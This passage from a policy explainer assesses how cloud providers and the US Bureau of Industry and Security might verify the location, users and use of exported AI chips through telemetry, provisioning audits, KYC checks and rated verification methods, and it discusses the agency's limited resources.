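The simplest check on use is to ask what the chips are for and compare the answer with the customer's business. A small biology laboratory that wants thousands of accelerators should raise questions. But a company that says it develops AI has a good reason to want almost any number, and INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwells were consistent with its business.

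A cloud provider can learn more about how customers use its chips without reading anything they store. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that providers already record the type and number of chips, how they are connected, and their power use, traffic and hours of use. Software trained on such records has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Training a large model keeps many chips busy for weeks, with regular bursts of traffic between them, while a service for the public is usually busier by day than by night.

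Software that is 95% accurate can still raise mostly false alarms when the provider is looking for something rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one alarm in six is correct. The provider can avoid most false alarms by ignoring small jobs. A more serious problem, which Ansari points out, is that nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work.

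Power use is a cruder signal. The 333 B200s at the November rule's threshold draw roughly half a megawatt, which would barely show on the electricity bill of a 100-megawatt data centre, but the operator can see that load on the meters for individual racks.

None of these records shows what a model is for. To tell an exempt video recommender from a chatbot, the provider would have to inspect the customer's software or rely on the customer's description of it.

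Measuring how much a customer uses is easier. In a provisioning audit, an auditor uses the provider's logs and bills to estimate how much computing each customer did. For example, a customer running 400 B200s for 90 days at 40% of their peak would do about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If the actual share of peak was between 20% and 50%, the total would be between 1.4 and 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

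The November rule avoids this uncertainty because its threshold applies to capacity. The same 400 chips have a combined TPP of 14.4 million, above the 12 million limit however heavily the customer uses them. An auditor only has to establish how many chips the customer could use.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers report twice a year. INF Tech's cluster could train about ten models of DeepSeek-V3's size between reports. The reports would help BIS punish a violation or refuse the next licence, but they would usually arrive too late to stop a training run.

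Each provider also sees only its own part of a customer's work, which Ansari identifies as a limit of both billing data and KYC checks. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. But to add up a customer's use across accounts, they must know which differently named companies have the same parent, so even measuring use depends on tracing ownership. Competing providers may be reluctant to show each other their customer lists, in which case they could report to BIS instead.

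### Ratings and resources

Avellar and Grunewald rated ten methods that they think could be in place within about a year.

| Method | What it checks | Already in use? | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Location | Something similar | Low | Little |
| On-site inspections | Location | Yes | High | A lot |
| Fixed video cameras | Location | Something similar | Medium | Some, for setup |
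| Guided video tours | Location | Something similar | Medium | Some |
| Random return requests | Location | No | High | Some |
| Timed replies | Location | No | High | Little |
| Enhanced KYC checks | User | Yes | Medium | Little |
| Audits of KYC checks | User | Something similar | Medium | Little |
| Comparison with line of business | Use | Something similar | Low | Little |
| Provisioning audits | Use | No | Medium | Some |

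To rate effectiveness, the two researchers considered three kinds of opponent: well-funded organisations linked to a state, companies that buy through shells or intermediaries, and brokers whose business is selling to forbidden destinations. "High" means all three would find the method difficult to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated opponent could get round it, and "low" means even a moderately funded opponent could defeat it alone. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they did not test the methods.

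The "high" rating for timed replies looks generous given the workarounds the paper itself describes, and CSET is more cautious about the same technology. Still, the general pattern is plausible. All three "high" ratings are for location checks, and no check on users or use is rated above "medium". A government that adds access controls to its shipment controls therefore has to rely more on the weaker methods.

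BIS also has to find people to do the work. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, which has to cover licensing, rule-writing and enforcement for all controlled goods. Prosecutors value the servers in the Super Micro case alone at more than five times that amount. BIS had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad in 2024, and AI chips are a small part of what they check. Avellar and Grunewald expect the agency to remain short of resources even if it gets the money.

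They would therefore leave much of the checking to exporters and independent auditors, with BIS handling the suspicious cases. BIS doesn't yet have a system for accrediting such auditors. If it sets one up, it will have to decide who chooses and pays them, because an auditor that depends on an operator's fees has a reason not to examine the operator's best customer closely.
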